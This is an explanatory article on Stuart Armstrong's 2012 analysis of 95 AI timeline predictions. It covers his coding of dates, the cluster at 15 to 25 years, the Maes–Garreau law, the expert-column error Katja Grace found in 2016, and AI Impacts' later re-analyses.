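# Stuart Armstrong's 2012 analysis of whether AI timeline predictions are getting better

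## The post and the predictions it collected

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the intellectual work a human can. People have been predicting when it will arrive since about 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how well computers would do by 2000 in the conversational test now named after him. A timeline prediction is a statement that gives a date for human-level AI, or that a reader can take as giving one. On 17 August 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* on the forum LessWrong. He compared 95 predictions and concluded that they had largely not improved. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, experts' predictions seemed similar to amateurs', and recent predictions looked much like those whose dates had already passed without such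 a machine appearing. Armstrong thought modern predictors probably shared their predecessors' biases, since experts in this field get almost no feedback on their forecasts, but he did not conclude that they were wrong. Only some of his comparisons held up under later checks.

The same analysis came out in several versions. On 22 August Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, put the spreadsheet online and explained his coding rules more fully. He also revised the post itself after readers asked about the predictors' ages, so the version now online contains a lifespan analysis that his collaborator Kaj Sotala worked out in the comments. In October he presented the results in a talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference that MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advertised for the 13th and 14th. Armstrong and Sotala's paper, *How We're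 Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), appeared in the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference in Pilsen, Czech Republic, on 5 and 6 November. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a journal article published online on 25 April 2014, summarised the timeline results and gave most of its space to case studies of five well-known predictions.

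### How the database came together

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the predictions, and Sotala analysed and categorised them. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned and paid for the work. Armstrong's contribution to the data was to assign the dates.

The database holds 257 statements from 1950 to 2012, 162 of which give no date. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction broadly, as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. This includes conditional claims (cheap, copyable human-level AI would cause mass unemployment), plans (scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer) and philosophical objections. The post's example of an objection is the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. The database includes all of these, but only the 95 timeline predictions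 bear on Armstrong's question.

It is hard to judge how thorough the search was. In the post, Armstrong called the list "necessarily incomplete". The 2012 paper says Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically, and by 2014 Armstrong and colleagues were describing an exhaustive search of the online literature. Even an exhaustive online search would presumably favour recent decades, because their magazines, interviews and blog posts are much easier to find on the web than a conference remark from 1962.

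The papers define AI, in what they call the old-fashioned sense, as a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance, and note that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be the less ambiguous modern term. The predictors had not agreed to this definition. When a member of the Summit audience asked whether he had sorted the predictions by what the predictors meant, Armstrong replied that he had not filtered them at all. He kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI", mainly because he had so little data that splitting it into categories would have left him able to say even less. That seems reasonable, but it means that the 95 dates do not all refer to the same event. Turing's forecast, which Armstrong pointed out on his graph, concerned a 30% pass rate in a conversation test. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made a clearer prediction, that a computer would pass the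 Turing test by 2029. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote of an "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala remark that it takes a careful reading of his paper to find out what would count as one.

### Turning statements into dates

Very few of the predictors had written anything as convenient as "a 50% chance by such a year". To compare them, Armstrong went through the list and reduced each prediction to a single year, its median date. The time to AI is then the number of years from the making of the prediction to that date. These were his rules:

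- For a range of years, he took the midpoint, rounded down. A prediction of "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032.
- Where the predictor gave a year a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- For a survey of many experts, he took the answer of the median expert, the one in the middle when the answers stand in order.
- Where the predictor spoke of a partial AI or of a superintelligent one, and gave no other estimate, he took the date as it stood.

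In every case, he also limited himself to either a date the predictor had given or the midpoint of a range.

The rule about partial and superintelligent AI looks the most questionable of the four. Someone who expects a childlike AI in 2020 presumably expects a human-level one later, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 may well expect human-level AI sooner. Armstrong defended the rule on the grounds that the list had about as many predictions of one kind as of the other, and few of either. The errors should then roughly cancel in an average. They would not cancel in a count of predictions within a given range of years, but with so few cases the effect is probably small.

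The dates also depend on how to read ambiguous wording that the rules don't cover. Armstrong said he read extracts from the original papers to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century" meant a range or only its end. Suppose someone said in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years. If the phrase gives an end date, the median date is 2020 and the time to AI is 30 years. If it gives a range from 1990 to 2020, the midpoint rule yields 2005 and the time to AI is 15 years. The table works through this invented example and two similar ones.

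| Invented statement, made in 1990 | Coded as an end date | Coded as a range |
|---|---|---|
| "within twenty years" | 2010 (20 years ahead) | 2000 (10 years ahead) |
| "within thirty years" | 2020 (30 years ahead) | 2005 (15 years ahead) |
| "within forty years" | 2030 (40 years ahead) | 2010 (20 years ahead) |

A coder who halves a prediction can move it into the 15-to-25-year band, as with thirty or forty years, or out of it, as with twenty. There is no obvious reason to think Armstrong's choices leaned one way, but the band is only ten years wide, and halving any of these numbers shifts it by at least that much.

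The research group AI Impacts, which cleaned and re-analysed the database from 2015 on, gives a starker example in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts preferred to take up to two dates from each statement: the latest year in which the speaker implied human-level AI was still unlikely to exist, and the earliest year in which they implied it was likely to exist. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first date. This method can also mislead, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

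Judging by a rough comparison of the two codings, the choice between them makes little difference to the broad picture. On AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data, the median of Armstrong's median dates is 2030, while the alternative coding gives medians of 2033 for the "unlikely" dates and 2037 for the "likely" ones. The averages differ more (2046 against 2067), but a few extreme outliers drive them. A shift of three to seven years could still noticeably change the share of predictions in a ten-year band.

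At the Summit, Armstrong called the process "somewhat subjective". He released two copies of the data, one with his median dates and one without. He advised anyone who wanted to make their own estimates to use the copy without his dates and settle on criteria beforehand.

### Who is missing and who counts twice

The most obvious gap in the timeline data is the people who thought human-level AI would never come. Their claims are among the 257 statements but not among the 95 timeline predictions, because "never" is not a date. This omission affects some decades more than others. According to Armstrong, flat claims of impossibility were frequent in the early days of computing and later became somewhat rarer, giving way to estimates of a century or two. A sceptic of the 1960s is therefore likely to be missing from the timeline data, while a sceptic of the 2000s may appear in it with a date in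 the 2100s. As a result, the early predictions make early opinion look more hopeful than it was.

Surveys cause a related problem because the median-expert rule reduces each one to a single entry. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people working in or around the field on when machines would reach adult human level. Sotala and Armstrong reported the answers in a follow-up post of February 2013, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. Nobody chose 5 years, one expert chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. The median of those 63 answers is 50 years, and Armstrong's rule gives that figure the same weight as one journalist's guess. The single entry also omits the 26 answers of more than 50 years. Armstrong had written in the original post that nobody before the 1990s gave a timeline of more than fifty years, and a commenter objected that a survey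 from the seventies or eighties had contained such answers. The commenter suggested splitting surveys into individual predictions where the published figures allowed it. Armstrong agreed that this was possible.

Sotala and Armstrong had gone back to Michie's poll because of another comment, in which the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that most people in the database had chosen to publish their views, and that people who expect AI soon have more reason to bring it up in public. He proposed separating these self-selected predictions from those collected in surveys of less selected groups. Michie's experts were much more pessimistic than the rest of the database, as Shulman's argument implies. The evidence is thin, as Sotala and Armstrong said themselves, because it comes from one poll with coarse answer categories. The comparison is also between experts polled in a single year and predictions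 made over six decades, so some of the difference may come from the mood of 1973.

AI Impacts later used more data, comparing seven surveys and interview series with public statements from similar groups of people. About half of the surveys gave clearly later dates, by as much as 23 years in one case, and the others gave roughly the same dates. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts put the overall gap at less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". Such a gap is plausible because surveys are usually anonymous, so they attract fewer people who want to publicize their views, and a far larger share of people will answer a survey than will volunteer a forecast in a prominent place. The database is still useful despite a gap of several years, but it records what people announce about AI, and the dates they announce are likely to be somewhat earlier than those the field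 believes.

Some individuals also appear more than once. Katja Grace of AI Impacts named Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the statistician I. J. Good in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), a post mainly about a different fault in the analysis. For his lifespan analysis, Sotala had about 65 predictions from people whose ages he could work with, and 46 after keeping only each person's earliest. Predictions from different people may not be independent either. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of the 2012 paper, Armstrong said his impression was that predictors very rarely cite one another, and a reader replied that forecasters can absorb each other's dates without citing anyone.

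AI Impacts removed survey summaries, duplicate records, predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, entries not really about general AI, and some data whose collection looked biased from the collection. It also added a few entries, which brought the total from 95 predictions to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the average moved from 2040 to 2046. The removed entries had evidently not distorted the typical date by much, though removing them could not correct for the absence of people who never published a date.

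One of the original 95 predictions was Armstrong's own, which he classed as non-expert. In an unpublished 2007 manuscript, he had predicted AI in 2207. The 2012 paper cites that manuscript as an example of a prediction based only on the predictor's feelings, and Armstrong wrote that he no longer stood by the date. At the Summit in October 2012, he said with 80% confidence that AI was between 5 and 100 years away.

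## What the numbers showed about distance, lifespan and expertise

### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

Armstrong first plotted a histogram of how far away the 95 predictions put AI, to check the stereotype that people predict new technology will arrive in 20 to 30 years. The predictions bunched somewhat sooner, with over a third lying 15 to 25 years ahead. Twelve lay more than 75 years ahead. Without those twelve, 40% fell between 15 and 25 years and 50% between 15 and 30. The rest tapered off gradually, apart from a slight rise at 50 years. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* pointed out that a rise of that size could easily be chance.

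Armstrong and Sotala counted the predictions that placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future. These made up 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The two labels later turned out to be misleading, but that does not change the total of 34 out of 95, or 36%.

Armstrong and Sotala considered whether incentives could explain the cluster of predictions around 20 years away. A date 20 years off is near enough for people to care about, so the predictor gets credit for working on something relevant, but too far off for anyone to show the prediction to be false during the predictor's career. Armstrong put the second point more bluntly at the Singularity Summit: "no one will tell you you've got it wrong any time soon". He and Sotala called the cluster "weak evidence" that experts do prefer this range.

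Even "weak" may overstate the support, because the 15-to-25-year range came from the same data used to test it. In August 2012 the stereotype was that AI is always 20 to 30 years away, and the histogram didn't support it. By the autumn, in the talk and the paper, the folk theory had become 15 to 25 years, and the same 95 predictions supported that. The predictions in the database do cluster there, but testing whether people favour that particular range would take a new set of predictions.

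The motive is even harder to establish, because a histogram shows only how far away the predicted dates were. Someone who has studied the problem and sincerely expects human-level AI in 20 years counts the same as someone who picked 20 years as a safe number. Honest guesses would probably cluster at some moderate distance anyway, since a date two years away looks silly when nobody has a working design, and most people have little to say about the 22nd century.

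A cluster can also come from the way predictions get into a collection. Besides the self-selection that Shulman had pointed out, AI Impacts describes a subtler effect. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a researcher collecting dates from the books will find only the earlier predictions.

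The original database had a more avoidable version of this fault. Kurzweil had a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years, from a survey that had apparently offered three answers: AI in the next 70 years, AI long after that, or no AI ever. The database kept only the first kind of answer as a prediction, so the survey question more or less fixed the distance. These problems don't explain why the histogram peaks at 20 years, but they do mean that its shape depends on how the predictions were collected as well as on what predictors believed or wanted.

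Michie's poll is a useful contrast because his respondents were answering a question rather than volunteering a date. About a quarter of them chose the 20-year option, and most chose 50 years or more. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that nearly three quarters of the predictions were too distant to have been proved wrong yet. The poll has its limits, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people in the field predict "twenty years" by habit.

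### The Maes–Garreau law

Armstrong also tested a second stereotype, the Maes–Garreau law, which is the claim that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just before the end of their own lives. For AI, the supposed reason is that a sufficiently clever machine might save them from dying. The evidence for the law was always anecdotal. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on his blog, The Technium. He traced it to Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to download their minds into computers and expected the means to arrive soon enough for them to use it.

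In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such downloading and plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. He said the dates matched in every case. Maes never wrote the talk up and did not keep the data, so nobody can check this. The journalist Joel Garreau later made a similar observation about other technologies. Kelly gathered a new set of predictions, this time of the "singularity", the upheaval expected to follow superhuman AI. Assuming everyone lives to 100, half the predictors would live to see it, which is a much weaker pattern than the one Brooks described.

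Kelly's wording of the law is also looser than the usual version. It requires only that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, whereas Armstrong looked for dates near the end of it. Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and counted the predictions that put AI within the predictor's lifetime. Of 65 predictions, 31 did and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 did and 27 did not. Both counts from this database fall somewhat short of the majority that Kelly's version requires.

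A commenter then asked how many predictions were close to the limit, since the law was mainly about that. Sotala subtracted each predictor's expected year of death from the year they predicted. For example, someone born in 1950 was expected to die in 2030, so a prediction of 2025 scored −5. For people already past 80, he used their current age as their life expectancy, a fix he called "somewhat ugly". He posted results for 37 people, ranging from −41 to 184. Six of the 37 (16%) were within five years of zero, and Armstrong wrote that he therefore saw no evidence for the law.

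The full list is less clear-cut than that figure suggests. Allowing ten years on either side of zero raises the count to 14 of 37, or 38%. The median is 2, so the typical predictor expected AI about two years after their own death. Armstrong thought most of the data lay "decades out" from zero, but only 18 of the 37 values are twenty or more years away. Sotala thought the values looked evenly distributed. As a rough check, 29 of them lie within 41 years of zero, and an even spread would put about seven of those within ten years of zero, half the actual 14.

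This still isn't evidence for the law, because an even spread is the wrong baseline. Suppose a 55-year-old says "twenty years" without considering their own death. On Sotala's assumption this person has 25 years left, so the prediction scores −5 and appears to fit the law. If predictions bunch at 15 to 25 years and many predictors are in their fifties and sixties, many scores will be near zero by arithmetic alone. Any such share, whether 16% or 38%, therefore needs a suitable baseline before it can count for or against the law. One reader of the post suggested getting one by pairing the predictions with the ages at random and counting how many fell within a lifetime. The reply was that the real result looked roughly like what chance would give, but it included no figure.

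In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions, probably because they put back the repeat predictions that Sotala had removed. They found that 12 (22%) gave dates within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the data did not support the law, but again did not say what share they would have expected by chance.

AI Impacts found a better test, the correlation between predictors' ages and their predicted time to AI, which needs neither a life expectancy nor a cut-off. If people tied their dates to their own deaths, a 60-year-old would on average give a time to AI some thirty years shorter than a 30-year-old would, and the correlation would be strongly negative. In its cleaned version of the database, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. This also counts against one form of the motive behind the 15-to-25-year cluster, that predictors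 choose dates that will outlast their careers. If they did, those near retirement could give much shorter times than those just starting out, but apparently they don't.

The correlation has its own weaknesses, because the dataset is small and a few dates centuries away can obscure a modest pattern among the rest. AI Impacts concluded that the law "probably does not hold" for human-level AI, but allowed that some other effect might be hiding a weak version of it. The law might also still hold for the predictions Maes started from, which were about mind uploading. Uploading, if it worked, would save the predictor's life fairly directly, while a machine that can do a person's intellectual work would not. People who badly want to live might therefore let that wish influence their dates for uploading but not for human-level AI. Nobody has the data to check this, since Maes's were lost.

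### Experts, amateurs and a misread column

The comparison between experts and amateurs attracted the most attention. In his post, Armstrong divided the predictors into 62 "experts", who had some expertise in a field relevant to AI, and 33 amateurs, such as journalists and writers. The two histograms looked much the same. The only differences he could see were that the amateurs lacked the small rise at 50 years and were relatively more likely to go beyond 75, and he asked what the experts' expertise was contributing. In the paper, he and Sotala called the similarity disturbing and thought it strongly hinted that both groups arrived at their dates through similar psychological processes. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014, when they reported a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates beyond 2100.

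One commenter said that with so little data, the differences Armstrong described were well within random fluctuation, and was over 95% confident that a formal test would find no difference between the groups. The commenter offered this as support, and Armstrong agreed. He said he had not run a formal test because, with so few data and so many possible biases, it "would only give us a spurious feeling of certainty".

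That is a fair reason for not running a test, but it is an equally good reason not to conclude that the groups were alike. The shares in the 16-to-25-year band were 34% and 39%. With groups of 62 and 33, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about twenty points in either direction, and repeat predictions by the same people make it wider. The two histograms could have looked like this even if experts favoured the band much more, or much less, than amateurs did.

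Another commenter suggested that the groups might agree because amateurs take their dates from respected experts. Armstrong thought this unlikely, arguing that amateurs who copied experts would give the same dates but not the same distribution of time to AI. His argument works if amateurs copy the dates a decade or two later, but an amateur who repeats an expert's date the following year also predicts nearly the same time to AI.

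In May 2016 Grace showed that the comparison was between predictions based on "expert authority" and predictions reached in other ways, not between experts and amateurs. Her main clue was that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It had eight categories for how a person had arrived at a prediction, including causal models, philosophical arguments and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions carried the label "expert authority", matching the number of experts in the paper, and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was what had happened. Sotala wrote the following month that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had let a flawed conclusion into the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but pleased that publishing the data had let someone catch it.

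"Expert authority" seems to have covered two kinds of prediction: those an expert made from intuition, without giving further reasons, and those a non-expert based on what experts thought. An expert who argued from a model of computer hardware would count as a non-expert, as would a journalist who consulted nobody. Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec each had predictions in both groups. As Grace remarked, it is less surprising that experts and non-experts predict alike "when they are literally the same people". Those five account for only a little over a tenth of the data, but other people were misclassified. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

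Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, so the column did track expertise to some degree. She still thought that little could be learned about experts from the result. Armstrong and Sotala had found only that predictions based on expert authority look much like predictions based on something else. This is probably true but not very interesting, because whether Kurzweil mentions hardware trends on a given occasion doesn't much change the date he gives.

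Sotala added that the error did not overturn the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI timelines. He pointed to the wide disagreement among experts, past predictions that had failed, and psychological research on the conditions under which people develop expertise. Those arguments don't depend on the column, but they concern only whether experts are reliable. Unreliable experts could still know more than journalists, and the 2012 analysis no longer provided any evidence on whether they do.

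Grace did not have time to classify people properly as experts or non-experts and redo the comparison. But AI Impacts had already sorted the people in its cleaned dataset by apparent field: AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups to replace the faulty graphs, and Grace published his figures with her correction. The first two columns of the table are his. The other two are AI Impacts' figures for predictions made since 2000, with the median date from which people implied that human-level AI was likely to exist.

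| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 | 41 |

AGI researchers and futurists expected human-level AI soonest, other AI researchers about two decades later, and people outside the field later still. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages fit counts of only 7 in 13 for AGI researchers, 6 in 22 for other AI researchers, 7 in 15 for futurists and 1 in 8 for the rest. If two of those seven AGI researchers had given a different date, their group's percentage would have fallen from 54% to 38%.

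He also thought that every group except the "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead. That seems overstated for AI researchers outside AGI, since nearly as many of them predicted it more than 75 years ahead. The range was also fifteen years wide, up from ten in 2012, yet it held about the same share of predictions across all groups, 36%. Part of the change must come from AI Impacts coding dates differently, but the original cluster is noticeably flatter in the cleaned data.

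The gap between the two kinds of researcher is the best-supported difference. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts it at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. Some of the gap could be due to when the predictions were made, since they span at least twelve years and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier. A Future of Humanity Institute survey also provides some evidence against such a gap, because computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers.

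If the gap is real, it could come from AGI researchers' greater knowledge or from who chooses to work on AGI. AI Impacts argues for the second explanation in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. People who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to make a career of it, so AGI researchers would tend to be optimists even before they learned anything from the work. The same would apply, less strongly, to AI research as a whole. AI Impacts took the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on this bias, which gives up to two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers and several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. It found it hard to rule out expertise as an explanation, though it thought greater knowledge could make people's predicted dates either earlier or later.

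## Whether newer predictions differed from failed ones

Armstrong asked in the title of his post whether AI timeline predictions were getting better. Human-level AI didn't exist yet, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong and the rest couldn't be checked, which meant he couldn't compare the accuracy of old and new predictions. Instead, he looked at whether recent forecasters put AI about as many years away as the forecasters who had already been wrong.

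### The argument from failed predictions

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions. Most dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. They plotted how far ahead these predictions had placed AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to their graphs for experts and non-experts. The argument they and the post built on this has four steps:

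1. Failed predictions have nearly the same spread of time to AI as the whole set.
2. People who forecast AI get almost no feedback, so biases should dominate their dates.
3. Modern forecasters with good information and no such biases would be very unlikely to reproduce their predecessors' spread.
4. Recent predictions therefore probably contain the same errors as the old ones.

In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong called the coincidence in the third step "extraordinarily unlikely". He was more careful about the fourth, writing that modern experts might have more information and better-calibrated guesses, and that "maybe AI really is imminent this time round". The paper's practical advice was to become much less certain about any predicted date, which is different from expecting AI to arrive later.

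The first step rests on only fifteen failed predictions. Each makes up about 7% of the total, so changing the dates of two or three would visibly change the histogram. Armstrong also compared the fifteen with a set that included them, which guarantees some resemblance.

At least one early entry also looks doubtful. In 1970 Darrach, the journalist the database listed as an expert, reported in *Life* magazine that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

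### Why experts might not learn

The second step comes from psychological research on when experts become good at their work. The paper reproduces a table from the psychologist James Shanteau, which Armstrong had posted the day before in *Competence in experts summary*. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau tried to reconcile research in which experts made flawed decisions with research in which they outclassed novices at nearly everything. He thought both were correct but incomplete, because competence depends partly on the task. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters showed real expertise, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did poorly.

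The table lists ten features that favour good performance and their opposites. Experts tend to do well when a problem is predictable, comes up repeatedly, splits into smaller parts and allows objective analysis. They tend to do badly when the problem is unique, when what they are judging keeps changing, or when they can't agree on what they are looking at. Armstrong and Sotala put most weight on feedback. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years can make only a few such predictions in a career and may die before the last one can be checked. The paper found just one feature clearly in the forecasters' favour, which is that people expect and tolerate errors.

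Later work broadly agrees with Shanteau. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival traditions in psychology, one known for exposing flawed intuitions and the other for studying skilled ones. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has been able to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's confidence in a judgement is not a reliable guide to its quality. Larrick and Feiler likewise argue, in the handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, that intuitive expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback from a predictable task.

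Armstrong and Sotala added a distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and people can often estimate how long it will take. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when one will arrive. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close, but that any such estimate would need much wider margins of error than an estimate of grind. They complained that many forecasters assumed AI would appear once computers reached some level of power, without showing that it needed no new insights.

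All this gives good reason to expect little skill from AI forecasters, but the argument holds only if their errors stayed the same for sixty years. A lack of feedback doesn't imply that, because people who are guessing could just as easily be too optimistic in one decade and too pessimistic in the next.

Forecasters also had some feedback, though it was poor. An individual might never learn that a forecast had failed, but colleagues could see that the machines of the 1960s had fallen short. Muehlhauser concluded from several histories of AI that most researchers had begun to recognise the difficulty by the early to mid 1970s, and that people in the field continued to remember the early hype. The collection he examined contained only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. So researchers did learn something from the early failures, though many may have responded by no longer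 giving dates.

I. J. Good predicted more than one date. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years ahead. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years ahead. The two predictions don't describe exactly the same event, but he had evidently responded to the slow progress. Over eight years his date moved 16 years later, and it was still not far from 20 years ahead.

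It is also unclear how badly experts should be expected to do. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predict some things well, such as the existence of the Higgs boson. AI looks like one of the harder cases, but AI Impacts had not investigated how much the features in Shanteau's table reduce accuracy. It also thought that the predictions could still be fairly informative as a group. They disagree by a century or so, so many must be wrong by decades, but the middle of the range could still be about right.

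### Short predictions fail first

Armstrong noticed one difference between his two graphs, that no failed prediction looked very far ahead. He said this was because early forecasters never looked more than fifty years ahead, and not because long predictions needed more time to fail. But the short time elapsed would have been enough to produce the difference. The database begins in 1950, so a prediction of more than fifty years could have failed by 2012 only if someone had made it before 1962. The century-long predictions of the 1990s and 2000s could not have appeared on the graph of failures.

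The same problem affects shorter predictions, and it undermines the whole comparison. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains it with an invented scenario, adapted here with round numbers. Suppose that people's prediction habits never change. In each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people make predictions. Ten say AI is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30.

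By 2012, all thirty predictions from 1980 have failed, because even the longest were for 2010. From 1990, the 10-year and 20-year predictions have failed, but the 30-year ones are for 2020. From 2000, only the 10-year predictions have failed. The failures are therefore skewed heavily towards shorter predictions, although the full set was evenly split between 10, 20 and 30 years.

| Predictions | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
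|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1980, 1990 and 2000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, failed by 2012 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Made in 2010, if the whole set is to match the failures | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Whole set, including 2010 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Now suppose that another ninety people make predictions in 2010. If they split evenly, as everyone before them did, the whole set will contain sixty predictions at each distance and look nothing like the failures. To make it match, sixty of the newcomers would have to say 10 years, thirty would have to say 20, and none could say 30. (Ninety is also the smallest number of newcomers that could produce a match. With fewer, the thirty existing 30-year predictions would make up too large a share.)

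If people's forecasting habits have changed, we should expect failed predictions to match predictions as a whole. Armstrong took this match as a sign that the habits hadn't changed. AI Impacts remarks that if past predictions were bad, a difference from them would seem to be good news about present ones.

The size of this bias depends on how long ago people made their predictions. If the groups in the example were a hundred years apart, every prediction except the newest would have had time to fail and the bias would disappear. AI Impacts judged that in the actual database, people typically predicted AI around twenty years ahead and the typical gap between predictions was also around twenty years, so the bias could be large. In Armstrong's defence, most of his fifteen failures were old. Any 1965 prediction of AI within 46 years would have failed by 2012, so the failures from that period probably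 include nearly all of its dated public predictions. The bias mainly affects predictions from about 1980 onwards. But the reversed conclusion, that newer predictions must be different, also depends on a close match between the failed and newer predictions, and fifteen failures are too few to establish that.

### Comparing old and new predictions directly

AI Impacts used a simpler comparison for its cleaned set of 65 predictions, sorting them by when they were made and ignoring whether they had failed. The correlation between the date of a prediction and its time to AI was 0.13, so later forecasters predicted a very slightly longer wait. If forecasters had agreed on a fixed date all along, say 2030, the correlation would have been −1, because the wait would have shrunk by a year with each passing year. Instead, the predicted dates got later by roughly a year for each year that passed.

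AI Impacts also split the predictions at the year 2000 and compared the share in each group that put AI's arrival within any given number of years. The largest gap was about 15 percentage points, which AI Impacts considered fairly likely to arise by chance. On this evidence, Armstrong was right that predictions had changed little, although his own comparison couldn't show it.

The evidence is weak, though. AI Impacts' breakdown by field includes only 18 people before 2000 and 41 after. With groups that small, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, would not detect a gap smaller than about 38 percentage points. Most of the predictions also fall within a twenty-year span, so they provide little evidence about longer trends.

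The people who made predictions before and after 2000 were not very different either. Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 forecasts came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of whom talked on the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts had removed repeat predictions only when they were less than ten years apart, so the same person could appear both before and after 2000. It is not surprising that people from the same circle predicted similar dates.

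Another problem with using this result to defend Armstrong's conclusion is that more than half of the pre-2000 predictions had not failed when he wrote, since their median date was 2024. A modern forecast could therefore closely resemble the forecasts of the 1990s without resembling any known to be wrong.

The oldest predictions do look different. The cleaned set contains six from before 1980, and all six put AI closer than the whole set's median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1.6%. That figure probably overstates the evidence for a difference, since the six were not independent, and several came from the founders of AI, who knew one another's work. Still, the public predictions most likely to have failed by 2012 seem to have been more optimistic than later ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong's argument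 requires.

Michie's poll, taken in 1972 and published in 1973, complicates this because its 63 answers had a median of fifty years. According to AI Impacts, that is longer than in all but two of the ten comparable surveys since 2005. However, the poll offered no option between twenty and fifty years, and Grace noted that people who thought thirty-five years might have rounded up. If the views of the twenty people who chose fifty were actually spread evenly between twenty and fifty, the median would fall to about 42 years, which is still well beyond the six public predictions. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article gives little detail about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

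The poll suggests that the early optimism came from a few prominent people more than from the field as a whole. Other evidence suggests this too. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also seemed to expect slow progress. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about timing than optimists did, and most early publications in AI don't mention it.

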